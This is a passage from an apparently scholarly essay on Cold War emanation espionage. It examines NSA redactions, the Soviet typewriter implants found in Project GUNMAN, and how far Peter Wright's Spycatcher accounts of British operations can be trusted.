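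"Seismics" presumably refers to vibration that travels through a floor or wall. Crypto Museum lists seismic signals among recognised TEMPEST phenomena. "Flooding" is harder to interpret. It could mean flooding a machine with radio energy from outside and reading what comes back, much as a retro-reflector works. If so, NSA was writing about active attacks on unmodified machines by 1972. A one-word heading is not enough evidence to confirm this reading, let alone to show that anyone had made such an attack work.

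The blank under "Anomalies" is easier to interpret, because Boak explains the subject in unredacted text. When a cipher machine feeds a radio transmitter directly, a faint trace of the original message may leak into the transmitter along with the enciphered text, and the transmitter broadcasts both at full power. Or the leak may slightly change the timing, shape or strength of the enciphered characters. Someone who records the broadcast could match these irregularities to the message.

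Such a leak would remove the main obstacle to emanation collection, the need for an antenna close to the target. The collector could work at home, in Boak's words "in a full-scale laboratory", with the best equipment available and no danger of arrest. NSA took the possibility seriously enough to have its listening stations record American cipher transmissions for several years so that its engineers could look for anomalies. Boak reports no proven case of real traffic being endangered. His next paragraph is blank in both copies and carries the code 25X3 in the 2015 copy. He begins the paragraph after that by remarking that he has talked enough about "the difficulties we face".

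Other papers, on what may be a related subject, are heavily redacted. NSA's *NACSEM 5112* (1975) concerns a problem with the cover name NONSTOP, and reviewers removed nearly all of its secret text, including the definition of the word. The volunteer who transcribed it suggests that NONSTOP may concern radio communication systems specifically, which would put it close to the anomalies that Boak describes. He recovered some of the deleted words by examining the photocopy and separating its layers of toner. Redacted text may therefore be recoverable from the physical copy as well as from inconsistent releases.

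### The missing limits in the test standard

NSA's *Compromising Emanations Laboratory Test Requirements, Electromagnetics* (1992), usually known as NSTISSAM TEMPEST/1-92, specified how laboratories should test equipment for compromising emanations. In May 1998 someone requested 22 TEMPEST documents, including this one. NSA (1999) released parts of two and wrote that most of the others remained secret. After an appeal, it released three more documents in full and five in part, so it had at first withheld more than it needed to.

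About half of the standard's 172 pages are blank. A reader can still learn how to measure the bandwidth of a receiver, calibrate a signal generator and lay out a test plan. But NSA deleted all 30 pages of the appendices that set the emission limits a machine must meet to pass at each of three levels of protection. It also deleted most of the tables and figures.

These deletions probably protected something still in use. The standard was less than seven years old when NSA released it, and NSA still described it as the national standard for certified equipment on a web page archived in 2012. NSA also knew that an adversary could learn from published American limits, because it had learned from Soviet ones. In 1954 the Soviet Union published limits on radio interference that were much stricter for teleprinters than for industrial motors or medical heating machines, although teleprinters produced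 less interference to begin with. Friedman and Boak both present this as a sign that Soviet engineers already understood compromising emanations.

A deletion in a released NSA paper does not by itself prove that the missing words were classified. In the same release, an appendix on automated testing is labelled "unclassified", as is each of its paragraphs, yet NSA deleted nearly all of the text. NSA must have relied on some other ground, perhaps a statute such as Public Law 86-36. The transcriber also recorded "unclassified" on the appendices of limits, although the label may belong only to their title pages.

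### What a surviving blank proves

A reader who sees a blank wants to know whether it hides something important, such as a collection method that still works. The answer depends on how often reviewers blank important passages and how often they blank harmless ones. In the language of probability:

$$\frac{P(\text{live}\mid\text{blank})}{P(\text{harmless}\mid\text{blank})}=\frac{P(\text{live})}{P(\text{harmless})}\times\frac{P(\text{blank}\mid\text{live})}{P(\text{blank}\mid\text{harmless})}$$

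Here "live" means that the passage describes a working method, and the last fraction measures how much the blank should change the reader's mind. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 per cent of the sensitive-looking passages in an old paper are live and the rest are harmless. If the first reviewers blank 95 per cent of the live passages and 50 per cent of the harmless ones, a blanked passage has about a 17 per cent chance of being live. Suppose an appeal panel then upholds 90 per cent of the blanks on live passages but only 20 per cent of those on harmless ones. A passage that is still blank after both reviews has about a 49 per cent chance of being live.

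The appeal restored most of the harmless deletions, including the reference to fish and chips. The passages still missing from the lectures are therefore probably more sensitive, on average, than those missing in 2008, and may not resemble the restored ones. But the list of cities shows that the panel can miss a harmless deletion, even when the agency has already published the deleted words.

The redacted paragraph after the one on anomalies is the most likely to describe a method that still works. Its context suggests an attack from a safe distance, and radio equipment can still leak one signal into another. The panel also kept the paragraph redacted, even though it often overrules agencies. However, the exemption code 25X3 covers cryptologic systems, so the paragraph might instead describe how a particular cipher machine failed. NSA might want to protect that too, if only because someone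 may have kept recordings of the old traffic.

There is some reason to doubt that the cuts in Boak's lectures protect an ally's secrets. A reader commenting on Schneier's 2015 post suggested that a missing passage on one-time pads might describe British practice. But the panel's decision on Boak cites only the exemptions for sources and methods and for cryptologic systems, together with Public Law 86-36, and not the exemption for foreign relations. Boak also says that Britain and Canada adopted the 50-foot policy in 1959, so the cooperation itself was not the secret. The panel could still have withheld British material on one of the grounds it cited. The question remains open for Friedman's article, because the marks on it don't distinguish an ally's information from NSA's own.

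Habit or oversight best explains the omission of the cities, and most likely nobody compared the two papers line by line. The services that planted the microphones already knew the locations. An official may have wanted to avoid the subject because the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland belonged to NATO by 2015, but this is a weaker explanation, since Friedman's article had already raised it and the panel did not rely on foreign relations as a reason.

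A new request could help to separate these explanations. The first volume of the lectures is dated July 1973, so its 50-year limit passed at the end of 2023, and NSA now needs a 50-year exemption to keep any part of it classified. If the paragraph after the one on anomalies came back blank, the code 50X1 would point to an intelligence method, 50X3 to a cipher system and 50X6 to a foreign government. A blank marked only with Public Law 86-36 would suggest that NSA could no longer justify classifying the text, or no longer tried to. The request would also show whether the cities had stayed blank by accident.

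Another paper on the same subject could be just as useful. Boak's explanation fills much of the gap under "Anomalies" in Friedman's paper, and a training manual or an ally's copy might do the same for "Flooding". A current standard that required tests for flooding would be stronger evidence that it is still a problem than any deletion in a 1972 paper, because it would show that the government still guards against it.

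### Boak's estimate of the threat

Boak ends the TEMPEST lecture by estimating that there were very few attacks and that they had only fragmentary success, and he advises against both panic and complacency. Such attacks were usually risky, and a foreign service had easier ways to get the same intelligence. It could steal cipher keys, recruit someone with access to them, or listen to the many messages that Americans still sent without encryption.

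The second volume of Boak's lectures, from 1981, contains a case that supports him. By late 1966 only about half of the reconnaissance drones that the United States sent over North Vietnam were coming back. Boak describes how a security team traced the problem to a voice link over which the crews discussed their flight plans, often days ahead, protected only by a weak code. The military replaced the code with proper cipher machines, and losses dropped sharply the next day. A few months later they rose again. This time the team blamed the distinctive call signs of the aircraft that launched the drones, and new call signs helped for a few weeks. After the military put encryption equipment on board, losses fell to one or two a year. If the team was right, the North Vietnamese had learned the drones' routes by listening to American communications, without going near a code room.

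The case also fits Boak's forecast, since the North Vietnamese apparently turned to a new source each time the Americans closed an old one. Boak expected that over the next five years or so, better encryption would deprive foreign services of easy traffic and give them more reason to try harder methods, such as collecting emanations. Receivers, recorders and analysis were also improving. Unless NSA could suppress the signals from its equipment in time, the potential threat might become an actual one.

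Boak adds that NSA's own collectors were already showing "a modest trend in that direction". Earlier in the lecture, he says that the signals intelligence community had become interested in using TEMPEST to gather intelligence, apparently by the early 1960s. These are rare official admissions that the United States wanted to collect emanations as well as guard against them. He gives no target, method or result, so his remarks are evidence of interest and perhaps of early use, but they don't show whether any collection produced useful intelligence.

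The estimate rests on little evidence about the Soviet Union. A foreign service with better equipment or more patience could have done better than NSA did in its own trials. The 1981 volume says that by about 1971 NSA's "essential ignorance" of hostile signals intelligence had become embarrassing. Boak gives the example of a Soviet ship that had spent months off Guam, where American bombers were based. He could not say whether it was collecting ordinary messages or compromising emanations. A receiver in a rented flat would have been harder to notice than the ship, so NSA might easily have missed one.

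The date of his estimate is also unclear. He gave the lectures in 1966, but the released text mentions events as late as November 1972, so his estimate of current attacks could refer to either date, and his five-year forecast could end in 1971 or 1977. The bugged typewriters that Americans later found in their Moscow embassy support his expectation that the Soviets would target office machines. However, the bugs were implants, and most of his lecture concerns passive interception.

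*NSTISSI 7000*, an instruction issued after his estimate, refers to an annual official assessment of the TEMPEST threat. It requires a review of certain sites that handle national security information, but adds that a review does not necessarily mean the site needs countermeasures. If the site does need them, the reviewer must recommend the most cost-effective ones.

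## Project GUNMAN and the limits of an official history

In 1984, during a search called Project GUNMAN, NSA found Soviet implants in typewriters from the American embassy in Moscow. Of the public cases in which a state took text from an office machine, this one has the most official detail. Engineers took the implants apart, the NSA historian Sharon Maneki later interviewed many of the people involved, and the agency has released three different versions of her history of the project. The case is a good test of how complete an official account can be when an agency is willing to publish one.

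### Sixteen typewriters

In August 1983 NSA learned that an ally had found a Soviet bug in equipment at one of its embassies. NSA's director, Lincoln Faurer, sent engineers to examine it. They judged it a major advance on earlier Soviet devices and assumed that the KGB had built others. Faurer trusted neither the State Department nor the CIA with his plan to check the US embassy in Moscow, so NSA took it to the White House, and President Ronald Reagan approved it in February 1984.

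The embassy's staff were told only that their communications were getting an upgrade. An NSA team brought in about 10 tons of new equipment and sent about 11 tons of old equipment to the agency's headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland, where some 25 people inspected and X-rayed it. On the evening of 23 July 1984, a technician examining an IBM Selectric typewriter spotted a coil that did not belong on its power switch. He X-rayed the whole machine and saw a mass of circuits inside a metal bar by the keyboard.

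Six of the 44 typewriters sent home contained implants. Inspectors then found seven more at the embassy and three at the consulate in Leningrad. NSA sorted the 16 implants into five generations, three powered by batteries and two by the mains. The first bugged typewriter had left for Moscow in October 1976.

The Selectric printed from a ball covered with characters. Each key moved a particular combination of six metal arms, which controlled how far the ball turned and tilted, so every keystroke produced a six-bit code. Crypto Museum's *IBM Selectric Bug* reconstructs how the KGB read this code. Its technicians replaced the arms with non-magnetic copies that had a strong magnet in the tip. They also replaced a support bar with a hollow one containing six magnetic sensors. When the typist pressed a key, the sensors detected which magnets had moved. The circuit reduced the six bits to four,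 stored up to eight characters and sent them out in a short radio burst at around 30, 60 or 90 megahertz. Soviet operators could switch the implant on and off from outside.

Four bits allow only 16 codes, but a Selectric II had 44 characters on each half of its ball. Nearly three keys on average therefore shared a code, and the listener had to work out from context which key the typist had pressed. The implant could not register spaces, backspaces or hyphens. The claim in the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Cryptologic Bytes* (2024) that the devices "copied everything being typed" is therefore wrong, although the Soviets could probably recover most of the text.

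The KGB put its own magnets into the typewriter to create a signal that its sensors could read, and its own transmitter to send the result, so this was not passive interception. The find proves that Soviet engineers could build and field an excellent implant, but it is not evidence that they could read an unmodified typewriter from across the street. Protection against passive interception may even have helped the KGB. Crypto Museum suggests that it could have chosen which machines to bug by looking for TEMPEST modifications, which only typewriters meant for sensitive work would have.

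### What the press got right in 1985

CBS News broke the story on 25 March 1985, relying on unnamed sources. It reported that the Soviets had bugged about a dozen typewriters in the Moscow embassy for at least a year, and that antennas hidden in the walls had relayed the signals to a listening post. The central claim was correct and the number was close, but the operation had started more than eight years earlier. William Casey, the director of the CIA, was furious and demanded a list of everyone NSA had briefed, but he gave up the search for the leaker because the list was too long.

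Journalists had more trouble with the mechanism. In June *Discover* magazine quoted a bugging expert who thought that a hidden microphone had timed the rotations of the ball. The idea was reasonable, since NSA already knew that microphones could pick up useful sounds from office machines. But an NSA engineer told Maneki that this bug relied on neither sound nor timing. *Time* guessed that the Soviets had somehow given each character "a distinguishing electronic or magnetic signature". Maneki offers this as an example of how little the press understood, but it is a fair summary of six magnets that move in a different pattern for each key.

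The anonymous sources were good evidence that the Soviets had used the bugs, but much weaker evidence of how the bugs worked or how long they had been in place.

### One history in three texts

Maneki first wrote her history as a Top Secret document. NSA released a redacted copy in January 2011 after a mandatory declassification review, with the approval of the CIA and the State Department. It then published rewritten editions for the public in 2012 and 2018. Readers can see where text was removed from the redacted copy, but the public editions don't mark those gaps.

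| Subject | Classified text, released 2011 | 2012 edition | 2018 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ally's bug | Mostly blank | In a foreign embassy, not in typewriters | Same |
| Hidden marks and light sensors that protected the shipments | Blank | Left out | Described |
| State Department's attitude to embassy security | "Lax" | Left out | "Lower priority" |
| Two State Department communications staff | Named | Unnamed | Unnamed |
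| Searches of other American embassies | Apparently blank | Left out | Mentioned, without results |
| Money from Congress for embassy security in 1986 | Probably blank | Left out | $35 million |

The passages about the CIA show how a public edition can hide a cut. In the classified version, Maneki writes that Faurer believed the CIA would mishandle the plan "because", and the rest of the sentence is blank. The public version ends the sentence after "plan", so a reader of the 2012 edition would not suspect that she had given a reason. The public editions also omit an interviewee's remark that the CIA or the State Department would have kept such a find quiet.

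A change in the order of two passages alters the case against the State Department. In the classified text, Maneki says that the Soviet Union banned its own diplomats from using electric typewriters for secret information, and then that the department took no action "despite these indications". In the 2012 version, the same complaint comes before the Soviet ban and directly after an inspection that found nothing, so it is unclear what the indications were. The 2018 edition refers to "other indicators" without naming any. Only the classified version presents the Soviets' own precautions as one of the warnings. Even there, a blank just before the passage seems to hide how or when the Americans learned of them.

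Her conclusions changed too. The classified text appears to say that GUNMAN showed the Soviets were [blank] interested [blank] in exploiting encrypted communications. The first blank is short enough to be "more" or "not", and the meaning depends on which word it was. The public editions replace the sentence with praise for Soviet innovation. The original sentence would be far more useful for judging what the KGB was after in the 1970s.

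The redactions were not always careful. Reviewers removed the name of the technician who found the first implant but twice left in "Mike". Crypto Museum gives his full name, Michael Arneson.

### The unnamed ally

None of the three texts names the government that gave the warning, but within two weeks of the CBS report, newspapers had published details suggesting it was likely France. *Soviets Spied on Embassy, French Say* (Dobbs, 1985), in the *Washington Post*, reported that the magazine *Le Point* had obtained a cable dated 11 January 1983 from the French embassy in Moscow. The cable said that staff had found bugs in all the embassy's teleprinters. *The World* (Los Angeles Times, 1985) put the number at six.

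Neither newspaper item linked the teleprinters to the American typewriters. But the equipment fits Maneki's description, and the French find came seven months before NSA heard of an ally's bug. Paul Kolbe, who spent 25 years in the CIA, partly as a chief of station, states in *Book Review* that the lead came from France. The identification of France as the ally is about as secure as it can be without official confirmation.

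NSA's reviewers marked some of the redactions about the ally with section 1.4(d) of the classification order, which covers foreign relations. A government may not want to confirm a newspaper report, especially if the other government has refused to comment, as France had. The CIA released its own clipping of Dobbs's article in January 2012, the same year NSA published a history that still omitted France.

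According to *Le Point*, the embassy installed its teleprinters between October 1976 and February 1977. The first bugged American typewriter left for Moscow in that same October. Together the dates suggest that the KGB was working against several embassies at once. Because of the omission, readers of the American history alone could only guess at this. The delay in acting on the ally's bug also let more bugged machines in. Four of the 13 bugged typewriters in Moscow arrived in January 1984, five months after NSA had learned of that bug.

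### How much the Soviets learned

After the discovery, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) tried to find out when the 16 machines had arrived, where they had been kept and who had used them. It failed, partly because the State Department routinely destroyed the relevant records every two years. Staff changed posts on about the same cycle, so few people could fill the gaps from memory. Without a list of offices and typists, nobody could reconstruct what had been typed on the machines.

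Yet Maneki gives the month each of the 16 machines was shipped or delivered. She does not explain how NSA knew this when the FBI could not establish the arrival dates. The dates may have come from the manufacturer or a shipping company, whose records would not show which desk a typewriter ended up on.

The dates show that most of the bugs were much less than eight years old by July 1984, although accounts of the case often speak of 16 typewriters and eight years. If every bug had worked from the month its typewriter was shipped until July 1984, the total would be about 60 machine-years, compared with about 124 if all 16 had worked since October 1976. Even 60 may be too high, because nobody has shown that the early batteries lasted or that the operators kept every bug switched on.

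The embassy needed 250 replacement Selectrics, but NSA could get only 50, so it replaced the typewriters in the most sensitive areas. Of the 44 typewriters it took away, six had implants, or about 14 per cent. Among the 200 or so that stayed behind, inspectors found seven, or between 3 and 4 per cent. The KGB therefore seems to have got its bugs into sensitive offices more often than chance would explain. Part of the difference may be because inspectors in Moscow missed implants that the team at Fort Meade would have caught.

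A State Department damage assessment team did report on GUNMAN. Maneki lists its report, dated 11 July 1985, in the notes to the classified text. The numbering places the reference in a passage that reviewers blanked, apparently at the end of her section on damage. The public editions omit both the passage and the note, so their readers don't learn that the team existed. The team may have concluded that it could not measure the loss. Researchers can now cite the report's title and date when requesting it. The notes also identify an NSA study from July 1991 on recovering text from bugged Selectric IIIs, which might show how much of a typical page the Soviets could read.

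Kolbe writes that the implants are not known to have exposed any CIA agent or operation, and that the agency used separate equipment for its own communications. The CIA, his former employer, had an interest in that conclusion, but it is consistent with what is known about the arrests of the agency's agents in Moscow, which have other explanations.

### The inspection of 1978

The finder of the first implant told Maneki that the discovery had been lucky, since after so many X-rays he could easily have missed it. The team had used 10,000 sheets of film, and a colleague worried about supplies had been discouraging wide use of X-rays. The finder noticed a coil on the power switch, which the older, battery-powered implants did not need. If all the machines at Fort Meade had contained the older type, he would have had to find the bug without that clue.

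American inspectors had examined typewriters at the embassy in 1978 and found no bugs. The technician assumed that any bug would draw power from the machine, so he X-rayed only the motor and the parts that supplied its power. Maneki explains that he missed the implants because they all ran on batteries at the time. This contradicts her chronology, in which the first mains-powered implant left for Moscow in November 1977. That typewriter may not have reached the embassy yet, or may not have been among those he examined. He may also have X-rayed a modified switch and failed to recognise it.

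Other inspections had little chance of success. Much of the inspectors' radio equipment dated from the 1950s and could not register such short bursts. The KGB had placed its signals close in frequency to those of Moscow television stations and could turn the implants off when inspectors were in the building. The design also suppressed the particular response that American bug detectors were built to pick up. Maneki infers that the Soviets knew how the inspection teams worked, but does not infer how they had found out.

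Also in 1978, searchers found an antenna in an embassy chimney. Maneki says the intelligence community never worked out its purpose. Crypto Museum, relying on another NSA history, Johnson's *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, reports that the antenna was cut for 60 and 90 megahertz, two of the three bands the implants used. Crypto Museum suggests that the antenna picked up the early bugs' weak signals and relayed them to the listening post.

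The match in frequency is weaker evidence than it looks, because the KGB had chosen those bands for their use by television stations, and an ordinary television aerial would match them too. But according to Kolbe, this antenna was movable and stood in a secret shaft inside the walls, an unlikely place for a television aerial. The shipping dates offer some further support, since none of the bugged typewriters found in Moscow was shipped between November 1977 and February 1982. The Soviets may have lost their relay in 1978 and needed time to build implants that worked without it, though the gap could equally reflect the embassy's purchasing.

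If the relay theory is right, CBS's sources were closer to the truth about antennas in the walls than later writers have acknowledged. Crypto Museum itself dismisses that part of the broadcast because inspectors had thoroughly searched the building, but the same inspectors had missed the bugs in the typewriters.

### Did the Americans expect only microphones?

NSA's own older papers cast doubt on Maneki's claim that before 1984 the United States believed the Soviets had used "only room audio bugs" against the embassy. In a 1972 NSA article, Jeffrey Friedman writes that searchers in Moscow in 1964 found more than the microphones. They found a large metal grid buried in the cement ceiling above the State Department's communications area, with a wire leading away from it, and another wire that ended in a fine mesh of hair-thin strands. Friedman also mentions "unpublicized gadgets" and puzzling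 finds and reports from Eastern Europe going back to 1953.

A grid above the room where clerks encrypted messages is hard to explain as part of a system for recording conversation. But Friedman presented it and the other finds as unanswered questions, and he may have chosen them to persuade colleagues that the threat was real. They show that some of NSA's specialists suspected the Soviets of collecting signals from machines, but they do not prove that the Soviets had succeeded.

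A narrower version of Maneki's statement is defensible. Until 1984 the Americans had probably never confirmed that a Soviet device was taking text from one of their office machines, and the people who inspected embassies may have expected microphones. But the statement does not describe what "the United States" believed, because the part of NSA that protected communications had been warning for years of threats other than microphones. Maneki also writes that the typewriters were the first equipment holding written text from which the Soviets had gathered information. But if the press reports are correct, the KGB was also bugging French teleprinters in much the same years, and the French found those bugs before the Americans found the ones in their typewriters.

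Her sources may explain the mistake. She relied heavily on interviews with people who had taken part in GUNMAN, most of them recorded more than 20 years after the events. These people knew the operation well but had less reason to recall a ceiling searched in 1964. NSA's files could do little to correct their accounts. NSA's *A Peek Behind The Scenes* describes old records kept in dismal conditions, with no trained archivists until the mid to late 1980s. It also says that agreements from the 1960s gave NSA's historians access to files on condition that their work was useful to the offices concerned and that senior staff could review it. Those terms may not have applied to Maneki, but she set out to show how NSA's leaders got a bureaucracy to act, and the emphasis on surprise suits that story.

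### Charles Gandy's version

The main rival account, *The Spy in Moscow Station* (2019), is also by an NSA insider, the agency's former director of research Eric Haseltine. It draws largely on interviews with Charles Gandy, an NSA engineer who rose to lead R9, the research group that helped analyse the implants. Haseltine also used declassified cables from the CIA and the Carter presidential library, so the book does not depend on memory alone.

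Haseltine's story begins in 1978, five years before the ally's warning, when the CIA's station chief in Moscow asked Gandy to help find out why the Soviets were beaming microwaves at the embassy and how they were catching the CIA's agents. According to Kolbe, Gandy recorded short bursts of radio signal during the visit that he could not trace. The bugged typewriters would have produced such bursts, and three or four of them had already left for Moscow by then. Gandy also believed that the Soviets could use the beams to extract information from unaltered speakers, typewriters and copiers. That would fit one possible meaning of the heading "Flooding" in Friedman's article, but Kolbe is reporting Haseltine's account of Gandy's opinion and cites no successful test.

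In this version, the Americans had a serious warning in 1978, but rivalry between agencies kept them from acting on it. Maneki mentions only that analysts had "misinterpreted clues", and she does not name Gandy in her public editions. Both accounts could be partly true. Gandy may have been right about the danger but lacked enough evidence to convince anyone until a captured device provided proof.

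Later accounts also describe the discovery differently. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Spy in Moscow Station* (2019), the historian Kristie Macrakis summarises Haseltine's account of Arneson, who thought a typewriter was a more likely hiding place than the cipher machines his colleagues were concentrating on. In the interview that Maneki quotes, the man who made the discovery says the team turned to the typewriters after examining all the cipher equipment. He may well have had a hunch, but he did not claim one there.

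Haseltine's weakest argument concerns the CIA's losses. He links the arrests of agents in Moscow to Soviet listening devices. Macrakis replies that human sources had betrayed most of those agents, and that Karl Koecher, a Czech translator, had betrayed one of the best known, Alexandr Ogorodnik. Kolbe makes the same objection and thinks some of Gandy's stories implausible, such as one in which young CIA officers ask an untrained engineer to work on the streets of Moscow. He writes that he heard "the sound of an axe being ground" as he read the book, and complains that Haseltine glosses over the French lead.

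Kolbe, who came from the CIA, also had a side in that quarrel. Haseltine and Gandy came from NSA, and Maneki wrote for NSA, whose director had kept the State Department and the CIA out of the planning. Their accounts are fairly convincing where they agree, as on the antenna and the implants. An outsider would need State Department and CIA papers from 1978 to 1983 to determine who ignored whom.

### What detection leaves out

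NSA found the bugged typewriters because an ally's earlier discovery of something else had served as a warning. Without that warning, the agency would not have shipped 11 tons of equipment home, and CBS's sources thought the bugs might still have been in place in 1985. Even with the warning, finding the bugs depended on one technician noticing a coil.

The number 16 is a minimum because it excludes any bugged typewriter that the embassy threw away before 1984 or that inspectors failed to recognise. In 2018 Maneki added that NSA had investigated American embassies worldwide, but she did not say what it found. The bugs were most likely installed while Soviet customs had the typewriters, an opportunity the KGB would not have had in most other countries. If a search elsewhere found nothing, the KGB might have had no access to the typewriters there, or it might have used a device the searchers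 did not know how to find.

The *Los Angeles Times* article *The Spying Game Returns With an Old-Fashioned Bug* describes devices hidden in the concrete of a new Moscow embassy, which also became public because the Americans found them. A history written by the victim cannot include an operation the victim never noticed, even if the historian is honest and little is redacted.

Such operations can become known only through the side that carried them out. The Christian Science Monitor's *There'll always be flies on the wall* retells a bugging story from KGB files that Vasili Mitrokhin smuggled out over many years before defecting in 1992. For operations by Western services, the nearest equivalent is usually a former officer who decides to talk.

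## Spycatcher as evidence for British operations

*Spycatcher* (1987), the memoir of former MI5 officer Peter Wright, is the fullest public account of how British intelligence collected emanations from foreign embassies in London. By his account, MI5 and GCHQ listened to a cipher machine at the Egyptian embassy in 1956, in an operation called ENGULF. From 1960 to 1963, in STOCKADE, they read French diplomatic messages from a faint signal on a cable. In RAFTER, MI5 searched for the radio receivers of Soviet spies.

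### Wright as a witness

Wright was the son of the Marconi Company's director of research and spent the Second World War at the Admiralty Research Laboratory. He began advising MI5 part-time in 1949 and joined it in the mid-1950s as its first full-time scientist. In 1964 he moved to counter-espionage and chaired FLUENCY, a joint committee that looked for Soviet agents inside MI5 and MI6. He came to believe that Roger Hollis, MI5's director general until 1965, was a Soviet agent. He retired in January 1976 and settled in Tasmania.

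Wright wrote the book with Paul Greengrass, a television journalist, so readers can't always tell what Wright remembered from what Greengrass polished. Anderson, in *Breaking the Code*, quotes *Spycatcher*'s best-known line, about bugging and burgling across London, as Wright's words "or those of his co-author".

When the book appeared, ENGULF was 31 years in the past. The Canadian historian Farr, in *Spycatcher*, a review from 1987, doubted that anyone could recall 21 crowded years so well, especially as Wright said he had destroyed his office diaries on retiring. Farr also noticed how often Wright returned to his pension, which took no account of 15 years at the Admiralty. The government knew about this. The National Archives' *The Spycatcher affair* reproduces a memorandum of July 1981 stating that Wright "still nourishes this grievance". (The memorandum makes a mistake of its own, placing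 his earlier service in the Army.)

Wright's grievance gave him a motive to portray MI5's leaders as fools or traitors, but less reason to invent successes for the service. In the technical chapters, where he is usually the hero, vanity and the need to sell a book are more likely than the grievance to have distorted his account.

Outsiders can now check one of Wright's claims about his technical work. He wrote that the Americans had no idea how the Great Seal bug operated and that he solved the problem for them in 10 weeks. According to Crypto Museum's *Peter Wright*, FBI papers made public in 2014 and 2015 show that the Americans understood the device very well in 1952 and could copy it. They probably kept this from him. Wright may therefore have described his work honestly but exaggerated its importance, because he knew only what his employers and allies let him see.

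### ENGULF and the Egyptian embassy

The Egyptian embassy enciphered its telegrams on a Hagelin machine, whose turning wheels controlled how each letter changed. Wright says that MI5 arranged a fault on the embassy's telephones, and that the engineers who came to mend it left a microphone in the cipher room. Each morning the clerk reset the wheels, which clicked as they turned. The listeners used the clicks to work out the positions of some wheels, and GCHQ calculated the rest. By his account, GCHQ then read the traffic throughout the Suez crisis, when Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt after it nationalised the canal.

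Even a partial answer would have helped enormously. The M-209, a widely used Hagelin model, had six wheels with 26, 25, 23, 21, 19 and 17 positions:

$$26 \times 25 \times 23 \times 21 \times 19 \times 17 = 101{,}405{,}850$$

If the sounds reveal the positions of the three largest wheels, only 6,783 combinations (21 × 19 × 17) remain. This calculation assumes that the analyst already knows the machine's internal settings, which clerks changed less often, and Egypt may have used a different model. But the method is valid, and NSA's telephone test on a cipher keyboard exploited the same kind of leak.

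Wright was well placed to describe the microphone and the experiments with it, but less so to know how GCHQ's analysts interpreted the recordings or what ministers thought of the results.

Released papers confirm parts of the setting. On 20 September 1956 the foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, wrote to GCHQ's director, Eric Jones, to praise its material on the countries of the Middle East. A Foreign Office minute shows that the Egyptian ambassador and his staff were still in London on 8 November, after Egypt had broken off relations, so there were still people there to operate the machine. NSA's *The Suez Crisis* (1988), a Top Secret history that the agency released in part in 2013, describes the United States as "dependent on British", but the words that follow are redacted. Its readable text does not mention a microphone in the embassy.

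Proof that Britain read Egyptian telegrams would not show that ENGULF was the reason. According to Crypto Museum, the manufacturer Boris Hagelin had a secret agreement with the Americans from 1951 to 1960 to weaken the cipher machines he sold to certain countries. The University of Warwick lists Suez among the events on which his company's machines supplied intelligence, although the CIA and its West German partner did not buy the company until 1970. If Egypt's machine was one of the weakened ones, the Americans had another way to read its telegrams and may have shared that method with Britain.

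Wright's largest claim about the operation's yield is that one telegram, about Soviet plans to mobilise aircraft against Britain, did as much as anything to make the prime minister, Anthony Eden, call off the attack. NSA's historian attributes the ceasefire to heavy American and international pressure, and adds that Washington had reason to think the Soviets were bluffing. London may have been more frightened than Washington, but Wright was not in the cabinet room. He also says that Soviet technicians who swept the embassy found the device and left it in place, perhaps because they wanted the British to hear the threat. If so, the telegram was partly a Soviet message to London and much less of an intelligence success.

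### STOCKADE and the French cable

The French embassy sent its enciphered messages along a cable that MI5 could reach. Wright says that he and his colleagues found a second, much fainter signal on the cable, which was the plain text of the messages leaking from the embassy's high-grade cipher machine. With equipment to separate the two signals, MI5 and GCHQ read French traffic for nearly three years, including during Britain's first application to join the European Economic Community. President Charles de Gaulle vetoed the application in January 1963, and Wright concedes that no amount of intelligence could have changed de Gaulle's mind.

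The physics is solid, since the CIA had recovered plain text from a signal line in much the same way in a 1951 experiment. *Whitehall wiring* (Aldrich, 2012), a study based largely on government files, describes the alarm in London in the early 1950s when officials learned that British cipher machines could also leak plain text, at up to 200 yards. Even the much admired Rockex II was potentially vulnerable. In 1953 the government created a separate London Communications Security Agency to protect its communications. Officials who knew that their own machines leaked had good reason to look for the same weakness in other countries' machines. That makes STOCKADE more likely, but records about defending British embassies don't show that Britain attacked a French one.

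A declassified American-British paper released by NSA proposes lending the French foreign ministry about 20 cipher machines, with more to follow, because the ministry's own systems and practices were insecure. The two allies therefore knew that French messages were exposed. However, the readable passage concerns weak ciphers, and an embassy that received better machines might have been quite a different target by 1960.

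Wright was close to this operation, and he gives enough detail for an engineer to follow the method. But nobody has yet published a British or French document that confirms it. His statement that verbatim copies of French telegrams went to the foreign secretary would be easy to verify if the files were open.

### RAFTER and the receivers

Most radio receivers of the period also produced a weak radio signal. They mixed the incoming station with a tone from an internal oscillator, which shifted it to a fixed intermediate frequency that the set could amplify easily. In a common design, the oscillator ran above the station by exactly that amount:

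$$f_{\text{oscillator}} = f_{\text{station}} + f_{\text{intermediate}}$$

A receiver with an intermediate frequency of 0.465 megahertz, tuned to a station at 10 megahertz, would leak a signal at 10.465 megahertz. Someone who detected the leak and knew the receiver's design could tell that it was switched on and which station it was tuned to. RAFTER was mainly a way of finding spies, because it could not reveal the content of the messages they received.

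*Peter Wright and MI5 begin "Operation Rafter"*, a University of Warwick page by the intelligence historian Richard Aldrich, compares the technique to the one television detector vans later used. MI5 started with vans in 1958, but cars, household radios and televisions caused interference. The Royal Air Force then flew the equipment in Lincoln and Anson aircraft and, by 1961, in two Vickers Varsities, WF389 and WL679, the second of which is now in the RAF Museum at Cosford. The flights ended in 1963 after a review of costs, because they were expensive and had produced little.

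The page has no footnotes, but the squadron and serial numbers suggest that it has a source besides the memoir. It also says that the CIA was dismayed in 1961 to learn that MI5 had told the FBI and the Canadians, but not the CIA, about the technique. This detail probably comes from Wright, because Farr's review quotes what is almost certainly the same story from page 151 of *Spycatcher*, in which a CIA officer remarks that the British might as well have told the Papuans.

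| Operation | Physical plausibility | Wright's position as a witness | Independent confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENGULF | High | Took part in the technical work; second-hand on its effect | GCHQ's Middle East intelligence confirmed, the microphone not |
| STOCKADE | High | Took part in the technical work; second-hand on its effect | The leak and French insecurity confirmed, the operation not |
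| RAFTER | Very high | Led the work | Partial, from details of the aircraft |

### Where the footnotes lead

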